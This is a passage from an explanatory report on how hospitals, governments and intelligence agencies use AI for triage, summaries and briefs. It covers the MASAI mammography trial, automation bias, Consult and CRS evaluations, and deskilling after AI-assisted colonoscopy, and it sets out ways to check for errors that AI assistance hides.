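| Read after the others | 20,000 | None | Two radiologists look, but later |
| Read by one radiologist | 13,000 | 35% | One radiologist looks |
| Not read | 6,000 | 70% | Nobody looks |

### What moving the threshold does

A higher threshold puts more people in the low-risk group, which saves more work but also leaves more cancers there. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated this with 114,229 past mammograms from one US centre. Of these, 864 came from women who received a cancer diagnosis within a year. The researchers scored the mammograms with Mirai, an open-source AI model, and calculated what would have happened if nobody had read those below a threshold:

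| | Threshold of 0.05 | Threshold of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Unread mammograms | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Cancers among them that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| False alarms avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |

Raising the threshold reduced the workload further but missed proportionally more cancers. Below the lower threshold, there was one cancer for every 839 mammograms. Raising the threshold to 0.20 removed another 44,093 mammograms from the workload, with one cancer for every 253.

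Radiologists with fewer scans to read might look more carefully at the rest. Bernstein and colleagues calculate that if radiologists caught 30% of the cancers they had previously missed above the threshold, the lower threshold would cause no overall increase in missed cancers, but the higher one would still add 121. The true percentage is unknown.

The higher threshold gives the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which is a standard formula for choosing a threshold. But because cancer is so rare, adding the two percentages amounts to accepting one more missed cancer for about every 131 healthy women whose scans nobody has to read. A hospital should know this before it uses the formula, because it may not want to accept that trade.

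A threshold can also stop working as intended when a hospital starts using it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that in a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, the data differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold needed recalibrating.

### What readers expect and what trainees see

In the illustrative example, 0.6% of people (one in 167) have cancer. After the AI sorts them into two groups, the rate is 0.04% (one in 2,333) in the low-risk group and 1.9% (one in 53) in the other. At 50 scans an hour, a radiologist who reads only low-risk scans will see a cancer about once every 47 hours, while a colleague who reads the others will see one about every hour.

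People are more likely to miss things they rarely find. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped extra mammograms into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported noticing. Six of them also read mammograms in a laboratory test where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers in ordinary work, where cancer was rare, than in the test.

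Expecting more cancer can lead people to report it more often without making them better at recognising it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated screening task in which researchers made targets more common by adding fake ones. Participants found more targets, but in one experiment their false alarms nearly tripled, so they were no better at telling targets from harmless images. A high-risk label could similarly lead radiologists to catch more cancers and raise more false alarms, while a low-risk label could reduce both.

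Expecting a scan to be normal can be useful. If only one person in 2,333 in the low-risk group has cancer, a faint shadow on a scan is very likely to be harmless, and it makes sense to be more hesitant to call the person back. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's scores for this reason. But the same expectation makes radiologists more likely to overlook the three people in the group who have cancer.

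Sorting also changes which scans trainees learn from. On average, 1,000 unsorted scans in the example contain 6 cancers, 1,000 from the high-risk group contain 19, and 1,000 from the low-risk group contain fewer than one. A trainee who reads only high-risk scans will see many cancers quickly, but the healthy scans in that group are mostly ones the AI rated as suspicious. The trainee may learn little about what an ordinary healthy breast looks like, which is one way never-skilling could begin.

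### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that AI triage can work comes from a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

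The AI gave each mammogram in its group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists saw only after looking at the unmarked images.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, give the workload and the numbers of cancers found:

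| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with AI and found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women, without a significant increase in false alarms.

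Interval cancers are cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They were the trial's main outcome because they include cancers that screening missed. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not increase them by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out an increase of more than 20%, but it doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) reported a 12% reduction without this caveat.

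The evidence for the rise in sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). The rise came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, since the rates imply only about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Screening with AI found 68 cancers that had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, compared with 45 without AI, and these are the most likely to lead to unnecessary treatment. But it also found 53 more invasive cancers, and no more of the lowest-grade non-invasive ones. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

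An earlier safety analysis by Lång and colleagues shows how well the AI sorted the mammograms in its group:

| AI score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The six cancers in the top row are only those that radiologists found at screening, so the table can't show how many they overlooked.

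MASAI tested one AI system with one make of mammography machine, and radiologists at a single centre did all the reading. Fifteen of the 16 had more than two years' experience, and under the trial's rules, anyone with less could not be a mammogram's only reader. This was a sensible precaution, but if a hospital made the rule permanent, new radiologists would see only the most suspicious 7% of mammograms unless the hospital gave them others. The trial also can't separate the effect of triage from the effect of the marks on the images.

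In the MASAI trial, the same radiologists read scans for both the AI-supported group and the standard group, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows that trials in which people switch between working with and without AI can mislead if working one way affects how they work the other way. For example, if using AI had made the radiologists worse at reading alone, the standard group's results would have been worse, which would have made the AI look better by comparison. There is little sign of this in MASAI, because the standard group's detection rate of 5.0 per 1,000 matched the screening programme's usual rate.

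A Spanish study of 31,301 women tested a system in which nobody reads low-risk mammograms. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the system cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But the share of women called back rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The detection rate is encouraging, but it doesn't include any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

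Leaving mammograms unread may also mean that nobody acts on symptoms the women have reported. In MASAI's safety analysis, about a quarter of the women called back after a single reading were called back because they had reported a symptom, such as a lump. A hospital that leaves low-risk mammograms unread needs another way to make sure somebody follows up these symptoms.

### When the AI is wrong

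MASAI measured average results, which can be good even if radiologists do badly on the cases the AI gets wrong. To study those cases, researchers usually plant errors in the AI's suggestions. Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

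In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This shows that automation bias can affect even experts. The experiment is a poor guide to how often this happens in hospitals, because real tools make far fewer errors and no patient's treatment depended on the radiologists' answers.

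How readers perform when the AI fails to give a warning matters more for triage. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But a low score from a triage AI could have the same effect as a missing prompt, since both suggest there is nothing to find.

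Doctors can also follow bad advice from language models. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI. Some received a model's ordinary suggestions on six written cases. For the others, the researchers added serious errors to the suggestions on three of the cases. Consulting the model was optional, but the doctors who had the faulty version still reasoned less accurately. The training didn't prevent this, though it may have reduced the harm. The trial couldn't measure any such reduction because it had no untrained group.

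*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also reports signs of overreliance in general practice, although it concerns diagnosis rather than triage. In this randomised study, AI made suggestions while doctors were still talking to the patient.

People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they were told it came from an AI or from a human expert. This matters when comparing AI with existing practice, because in MASAI's standard group the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment and might have been influenced by it.

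### When doctors ignore good advice

Doctors sometimes underuse AI. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. According to Sánchez, those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. They didn't test this, and poorly worded prompts could also explain the result. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its score is weak evidence of how current systems would perform.

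In the MASAI trial, radiologists often overruled the AI. The system specially flagged the 1% or so of mammograms with the highest scores, and radiologists were told to call these women back unless the flag was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 189 of the 490 women flagged in the safety analysis, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. The radiologists may well have been right about the other 301, since even at this level most flags could be false alarms. The analysis was done too early to tell whether any of those women later developed cancer.

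Frequent false alarms give doctors a reason to stop paying attention. Sánchez describes an evaluation of a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, only 12% of the system's alerts were correct. With about seven false alarms for every real one, a doctor who ignores an alert will usually be right but will sometimes leave a very sick patient waiting.

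Beger and colleagues cite an experiment with 140 radiologists in which some did noticeably worse with AI than without it. Neither experience nor familiarity with AI predicted which radiologists would do worse, so a hospital can't avoid the problem just by giving the tool to senior staff.

Doctors' habits may also change as they get used to a tool. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist human decisions and found that only 51 accounted for such changes. A trial that averages results over several months could miss a slow shift towards accepting or ignoring all of the tool's advice.

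### Why errors in the low-risk group stay hidden

The sepsis system also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Hundreds of US hospitals had started using it before anyone evaluated it independently, and its poor performance had gone unrecognised. Doctors saw one patient at a time, so they could not tell how often the system failed overall.

In cancer screening, further tests usually identify a false alarm within weeks, but a missed cancer may not be found until a year later, at another hospital where nobody knows about the AI's score.

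A hospital that checks its AI only against cancers found at screening will overestimate how well the AI detects cancer. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports how an AI system scored past mammograms from 1,254 women with breast cancer. The system gave the top score of 10 to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40.0% of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. It gave scores of 7 or below to 26 cancers found at screening and 109 interval cancers. A check without follow-up would have left out about four-fifths of these low-scoring cancers. The sample deliberately included many cancers, so these figures aren't error rates for ordinary screening.

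A software update can make an AI better at flagging cancers that radiologists already find, but no better at flagging those they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the share hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

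### How to find the hidden errors

The most complete way to find these errors is to follow up everyone who was screened. A hospital can check a cancer registry for each person, at least until their next screening, and count the cancers at each AI score. It should keep the original scores and the software version so that it can tell which system made each mistake.

Many interval cancers don't result from reading errors, because the tumour may have been invisible or absent at the time of screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in 37 (31%). A hospital that repeats this exercise should mix in mammograms from healthy women, because a radiologist who knows that cancer developed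 later may see signs that nobody could reasonably have spotted at screening.

Follow-up also has to measure the right outcome. Sánchez describes software that selected US patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software gave them lower scores and selected too few of them. Comparing its predictions with actual costs would not have revealed the problem. When researchers simulated a version based on illness instead, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

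The main drawback of follow-up is that it takes years. Random second readings are much faster, but they can easily miss rare errors. In the illustrative example, suppose a radiologist rereads 500 of the 7,000 low-risk scans, which takes about ten hours. The sample has only about a 20% chance of including any of the three cancers. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the hospital would have to reread about 4,400 scans and would lose much of the time it had saved.

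Second readings are much better at catching a serious failure than at measuring a small error rate. If a faulty update put 30 of the 60 cancers in the low-risk group, a sample of 500 would have about an 89% chance of including at least one of them. A hospital can therefore use second readings to detect serious failures quickly, and follow-up to measure the smaller error rate that remains.

As with checks on summaries, the person who does the second reading shouldn't know what the AI concluded, so the hospital should mix the low-risk scans with others. It also helps to draw extra scans from just below the threshold, where cancers are more common. In MASAI, mammograms scored 8 or 9 had about 24 times the rate of detected cancers of those scored 1 to 7. But some of the sample should come from the lowest scores, because a faulty system could give any score to a scan that shows cancer.

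## Briefing policymakers with AI

A minister who doubts a brief will find it harder to check than a hospital that doubts its triage system. The hospital can go back to the scans, but a brief can combine satellite images, statistics, letters and other people's reports, most of which several officials have already condensed.

Policymakers relied on other people to examine evidence for them long before AI. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, who writes under a pen name for the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating "their senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. If the service then delegates part of that work to AI, policymakers are two steps removed from the evidence.

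### From evidence to brief

Suppose a minister is deciding whether to replace a water regulator. Officials first collect evidence, such as inspection records, company accounts and letters from the public. They select what seems relevant and analyse it, perhaps by comparing explanations for a rise in sewage spills. Someone drafts a two-page brief. Other departments and senior officials then clear it by checking its claims, asking for changes and approving it. Each step removes some information, and the minister may get the conclusion without the doubts, an effect called uncertainty absorption.

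AI now helps with most of these steps. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes software at the US National Security Agency that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so analysts can concentrate on a small fraction of the millions of intercepted communications. The CIA's OSIRIS platform summarises public sources and answers analysts' questions about them. In Britain, the Regulatory Policy Committee (2025), which scrutinises the government's assessments of new regulations, uses AI to search its past opinions and write first drafts of routine documents.

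Clearance has changed less. According to The Cipher Brief, an analyst may receive AI's findings in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment and for someone to validate the sources. The delay is frustrating, but it gives people who know the subject a chance to object. If AI doubles the number of drafts but the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers have half as long for each draft.

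AI can do some of the checking too. The Regulatory Policy Committee found AI could check whether an assessment had followed the Treasury's method, but not whether the assumptions made sense for the policy. It flagged everything when given strict instructions and missed real gaps when given lenient ones. The committee was describing tools from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### How one account hides a disagreement

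Suppose the minister's colleague in the foreign ministry asks how likely a ceasefire is to last six months. One embassy puts the chance at 80% and another at 20%. If the brief combines these into "a roughly even chance", it reads the same as if both embassies had said 50%. But the disagreement calls for a different response, because one embassy may know something the other doesn't, and a telephone call to each might settle the matter.

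A well-known example from before AI is a slide about the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's left wing during launch. Engineers at Boeing used a computer model to estimate the damage and presented their results to NASA while the crew was in orbit. One slide was headed "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". This meant that in earlier tests the model had tended to predict more damage to the shuttle's protective tiles than occurred.

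The last lines of the slide undermined the heading. They gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests that supported the reassuring conclusion. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) criticised the slide in its *Report*, drawing on an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information. The Board concluded that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at risk, and that explanations and supporting evidence tend to disappear as information moves up an organisation. A better slide might have given managers more reason to get pictures of the wing, as some engineers had wanted. It would not have identified the damage, because the slide was about the tiles and the fatal hole was in the front edge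 of the wing.

The engineering team had disclosed its doubt on the slide, but where a busy reader would give it little weight. AI summaries carry a similar risk, since language models often present limited findings as broader ones.

AI could also help preserve disagreement. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that a finished report usually omits the alternative explanations that analysts considered and their doubts about sources. It proposes that analysts record each of these judgements as they make it, with AI handling the volume of records, so that a reader can search the reasoning behind a conclusion.

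Such a record would also let organisations score analysts' forecasts against events. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gave an 80% chance to something that then happened scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, while one who said 50% scores 0.25. The article was written by people who build systems of this kind, and they acknowledge that theirs has no long track record yet. They also want human analysts to supply the reasoning, because a model's explanations of its own conclusions are unreliable.

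### The CIA's first AI-generated report

CIA deputy director Michael Ellis described the agency's plans in an April 2026 speech. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a CIA intelligence report as written with no human involvement. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, calls the report fully autonomous. Neither Defense One nor Semafor gives its subject or mentions whether anyone reviewed it before it reached a reader. The report is therefore evidence that the agency is willing to try automated report writing, but not evidence of the report's quality.

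The CIA's plans for everyday work matter more than one report. According to Semafor, the agency intends to build AI "co-workers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. They will draft key judgements (a report's main conclusions), edit text, check drafts against the agency's standards and flag trends for people to review. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

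It is hard to draft a key judgement without doing some of the thinking, although Ellis said AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". An analyst who starts with a draft only has to decide whether to change it, instead of deciding what the evidence means before writing anything. The data analysts in Anthropic's experiment usually accepted their AI agent's choice. Intelligence analysts may be more sceptical, since their training emphasises alternative explanations. They could protect their own judgement by writing down a conclusion before they read the AI's version.

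Analysts also have to tell readers what AI contributed. The Cipher Brief reports that the CIA's analysts are experimenting with how to validate and cite AI's findings, including how much confidence to attach to them. Until they settle this, a policymaker may not know whether "we assess" refers to an expert's conclusion or to an AI draft that an expert approved.

### The strike on a school in Minab

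Old intelligence can do more harm when AI helps people act on it quickly. The Cipher Brief reports that AI combined targeting data to support strikes on roughly 13,000 targets in the 38-day US air campaign against Iran. In February 2026, at the start of the war, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

The cause of the school strike is still in dispute. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes how Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the software company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

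Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so nobody outside the investigation can say how much AI contributed.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. If the information about the building was out of date, a human planner working without AI could have made the same mistake. AI may have made people less likely to notice the mistake, because 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. But planners may have prepared many of the targets well in advance, so this figure doesn't show how long people spent on each one.

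### Sorting 50,000 responses in two hours

Governments also use AI to find out what the public thinks. The Independent Water Commission asked for evidence on water regulation in England and Wales between 27 February and 23 April 2025, and received more than 50,000 responses. Horton (2025) reports in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days* that a government tool called Consult grouped the responses into themes in about two hours. The commission's review informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

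According to PublicTechnology, the sorting cost £240 and experts then spent 22 hours checking it. That is about 1.6 seconds per response. When reviewers checked Consult's work on a different consultation, they took a median of 19 seconds per response. At that speed, the experts could have checked about 4,200 responses in 22 hours, or 8% of the total. If the 22 hours were the total staff time, they probably checked a sample. A sample of that size would be large enough to estimate how often the tool makes mistakes, but nobody would have read most of the responses during the check.

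Consult first suggests a list of themes, which officials can edit before they approve it. Language models then assign one or more of the approved themes to each response. A dashboard shows officials how often each theme appears and lets them open the original responses.

### How evaluators measured agreement

Consult's developers used the F1 score to compare it with people. For each response, the score is twice the number of themes that two lists share, divided by the combined length of the lists. If Consult assigns "bills" and "sewage" to a response, and a reviewer keeps both but adds "leaks", the score is (2 × 2) ÷ (2 + 3), or 0.8. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. The evaluators then average the scores.

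DSIT's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, an announcement by Britain's technology department, gives the scores for the water responses. There are two because the evaluation compared Consult with two groups of reviewers. *Insights*, a collection of evaluations by the government team that built the tool, adds how often reviewers left its themes unchanged. The team's most detailed account, Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), covers a consultation on disability benefits and employment support:

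| | Water | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Consult compared with reviewers (F1) | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Reviewers compared with each other (F1) | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Responses where reviewers changed nothing | 64% to 69% | 73% |

Agreement between Consult and the reviewers was higher than agreement among the reviewers, and the Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process. However, the reviewers in the benefits evaluation saw Consult's themes before choosing their own, which makes the comparison much less impressive.

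Suppose one reviewer adds "leaks" to Consult's two themes and another adds "rivers" instead. Each reviewer's list scores 0.8 against Consult's, but the two reviewers' lists score only (2 × 2) ÷ (3 + 3), or 0.67, against each other. Consult's list appears to match the reviewers' lists better than they match each other, even though both reviewers thought it had missed something. Almost any list that two people edit separately will have this advantage. Reviewers in a hurry may also leave a doubtful theme in place. A fairer test would have people sort the responses without seeing the AI's answer.

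The evaluation is more convincing about which themes were most common. The team ranked the themes in the benefits consultation by how often they appeared, before and after the reviewers' changes. Themes moved by half a place on average, and only four of 140 moved by more than two places. A minister asking for the most common concerns would have received much the same list either way, although these rankings also depend on reviewers who had seen Consult's answer.

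The ranking left out rarer concerns, because it excluded any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers to a question. If 50,000 people answered a question, a concern that 2,400 of them raised would be left out. The reviewers also added 19,047 themes to individual responses and removed 6,498, so in their view Consult missed relevant themes about three times as often as it assigned wrong ones. In 4.5% of responses, they found a real point that no theme on the list covered.

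### Why Congress's researchers rejected nearly every summary

The US Congressional Research Service (CRS), which provides non-partisan research to Congress, spent two years testing six AI models on summarising about 1,000 bills. Less than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* reports these figures from a June 2026 hearing with the CRS director, Karen Donfried. Legis1, a congressional information service, puts the number of summaries at 3,000, so fewer than 90 passed.

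Neither FedScoop nor Legis1 names the six models. The tests seem to have begun around 2024, since Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024) reports that CRS was already developing five models for this purpose in March 2024. Some of the failures may come from models far weaker than those available in 2026.

A combined pass rate can also hide differences between models. If each model wrote 500 of the 3,000 summaries and one model wrote all those that passed, that model's pass rate could be almost 18%. This would still be poor, but it would give CRS a reason to study that model further. It would also help to know how many first drafts by human analysts pass without changes. A summary that fails because it needs one correction may still save an analyst an hour.

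CRS is still pursuing AI. In the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, Donfried describes dividing the work into smaller steps. AI might begin by identifying which bills will soon reach the House or Senate floor, so that analysts can summarise those first. This triage could fail in the same way if the AI overlooks an important bill. CRS also plans to compare five commercial tools over 12 months in the 2027 fiscal year.

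Consult's 0.8 and CRS's 3% reflect different standards, so they don't show that AI is good at British consultations and bad at American laws. Consult received partial credit for putting a response under some of the right headings. A bill summary had to meet a standard for finished work, because leaving out one exception could mislead a legislator about who the law would affect.

CRS's standards also protect only people who read its summaries. In the Committee on House Administration's *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, the chairman describes how Representative Keith Self's staff built their own AI tool to summarise new bills, and some offices already submit text that AI helped to write. These tools may be accurate, but legislators need to know whether anyone has tested them as strictly as CRS tested its six models.

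### What an official learns from 500 responses

If AI doesn't read most of the messages sent to a government, quite likely nobody will read them carefully. Noveck (2025) told Congress that it receives more than 81 million communications a year, or about 151,000 for each member. Congress has roughly 40% fewer committee staff than in 1980, and the expertise in its research and audit bodies has shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s.

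Reading 50,000 consultation responses at two minutes each would take one person almost 1,700 hours, or about a year of full-time work. AI can sort them before the policy is settled and apply the same list of themes to every response, while a tired team might not manage either.

A table of themes leaves out most of what people wrote. Suppose a tenant writes about paying for a neighbour's leak because their homes share a meter, and an engineer explains that a treatment plant overflows after light rain because a pump is too small. The table counts the first response under "high bills" and the second under "sewage". A minister who sees only the table does not learn about the shared meter or the pump.

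An official could read 500 of the responses in about 17 hours. A random sample of that size would give a useful check on the table, since a theme in 31% of all responses should appear in about 27% to 35% of the sample. The sample would almost certainly include a point that one person in 100 had made, but it would have only about a 39% chance of including a point that one person in 1,000 had made, even though 50 people had written about it.

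AI can help find these rarer points. *AI consultation analysis tool CAT evaluation* describes a different British government tool that looks for rare themes as well as common ones. The evaluation estimates that it saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation. An official who reads 500 random responses and then asks the tool for unusual ones gets a better view than from either method alone.

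When a consultation draws fewer responses, officials may still need to read them all. Consult helped one British team find themes faster in 800 responses about digital inclusion, but *Insights* reports that the team had to read every response to write its full report. Even with the responses grouped, the team still needed to know what people meant.

Consultation responses cannot measure public opinion as a poll does, however carefully someone tabulates or reads them, because people choose whether to respond and a campaign can produce thousands of similar letters. One informed objection may deserve more attention than all of those letters, but someone has to recognise that it is informed.

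### What to ask of a brief

A policymaker can't repeat all this work, but can ask for a brief that makes its weak points easy to find. Take a sentence such as "Respondents support replacing the regulator." A more useful version, with invented figures, would be:

"Of 50,000 responses, 58% supported replacing the regulator, but most of the water engineers who replied opposed it. AI sorted the responses. Priya Shah read 500 of them, chosen at random, and found complaints about shared meters, which our list of themes does not cover. We have not yet analysed 1,200 handwritten letters."

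This takes a few more seconds to read but lets the minister ask follow-up questions, such as why the engineers disagree or whether the handwritten letters come mostly from older customers.

Each important statement in a brief should link to the passage, image or data behind it and give the date that evidence was collected, because a new brief can rely on a photograph that is years old. An adviser should open the links behind the two or three claims that would change the decision if they were wrong. The adviser should also check whether several sources got their information from the same place, because three reports that repeat one informant are no stronger evidence than one.

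Officials who disagree with the conclusion should write their objection themselves, because a summary by the drafter or an AI system can unintentionally soften it. The brief should give the best evidence for the objection and explain what would show which side is right. If the brief reports no disagreement, the policymaker can ask who looked for it.

Omissions from the brief are harder to ask about, because the person who wrote it may not know what they are. The team can at least list the sources it didn't examine, any material the AI couldn't process and the points that fitted none of its categories. For an important decision, the policymaker should also ask somebody who has read many of the originals what surprised them, because someone who has read only the AI's summary will find that difficult to answer.

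## Testing whether staff can still work without AI

Asking colleagues what surprised them in the originals gives only a rough idea of whether they still know the material. An organisation that relies on people to catch an AI system's mistakes, or to take over when it fails, has to measure how well they work without it. This is difficult to measure. In colonoscopy, the best-studied example, the three main studies appear to disagree.

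### Why results with AI are no guide

Suppose benefits officers working alone notice 70% of fraudulent applications, and an AI system flags 80%. If their misses are unrelated, only 20% × 30%, or 6%, of the frauds get past both, so together they catch 94%. If the officers' skill then declines until they notice only 50%, the combined figure falls only to 90%. If a software update then raised the AI's share to 90%, the combined figure would rise to 95%, and the office would report better results than before the decline, even though its officers would miss half the frauds when working alone.

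Much of the research on AI in colonoscopy has this limitation. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Detection software draws boxes on the screen around anything that looks like a growth.

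*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. The adenoma detection rate was 17% higher, in relative terms, when the doctors had AI. None of the trials went on to test the same doctors without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a similar benefit in a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, which compared 42 facilities with AI and 97 without it. These results are good evidence that the software helps while it is on, but they don't show how those doctors would do if it went down.

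### The order of the test

A test of unaided performance has four parts:

1. Measure how well people do the task before they have AI.
2. Let them use the AI in ordinary work, and record how often they use it and for how long.
3. Switch it off and measure them again. Keep the results for the first few cases separate, because people may recover quickly.
4. Make sure the cases in both measurements are equally difficult, and that each person does a similar share of them both times.

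An organisation that already uses AI can no longer test its staff before they start using it. It can instead compare them with similar people who have never used the tool, but the two groups may have differed from the start.

Even a complete before-and-after test can mislead, because performance also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Wang and Baiocchi therefore define a "skilling effect", which compares people whose AI has just been taken away with people who never had it. For example, officers who used AI might catch 80% of frauds at the start and 74% when it is switched off. If fraudsters became more careful over the same period, officers who never had AI might have slipped too, from 80% to 77%. The skilling effect would then be a loss of three percentage points rather than six.

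To measure this, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that randomly assigns some people to have AI throughout, some never to have it, and the rest to start or stop using it at different times. The staggered stopping dates show whether people lose more skill after longer use. Each comparison uses only some of the participants, so the trial needs a lot of people. A small office could run a simpler trial in which it gives the AI to a randomly chosen half of its staff, switches it off for a test after a few months, and only then gives it to everyone.

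### The fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced detection software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

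Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before they had AI, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI after they had begun using it. This was a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma (the number of examinations that found one divided by the number that didn't) were 31% lower after the doctors had used AI (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

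A fall of this size could matter for patients. Altal and colleagues cite research linking each additional percentage point in the detection rate to about a 3% lower risk of later bowel cancer.

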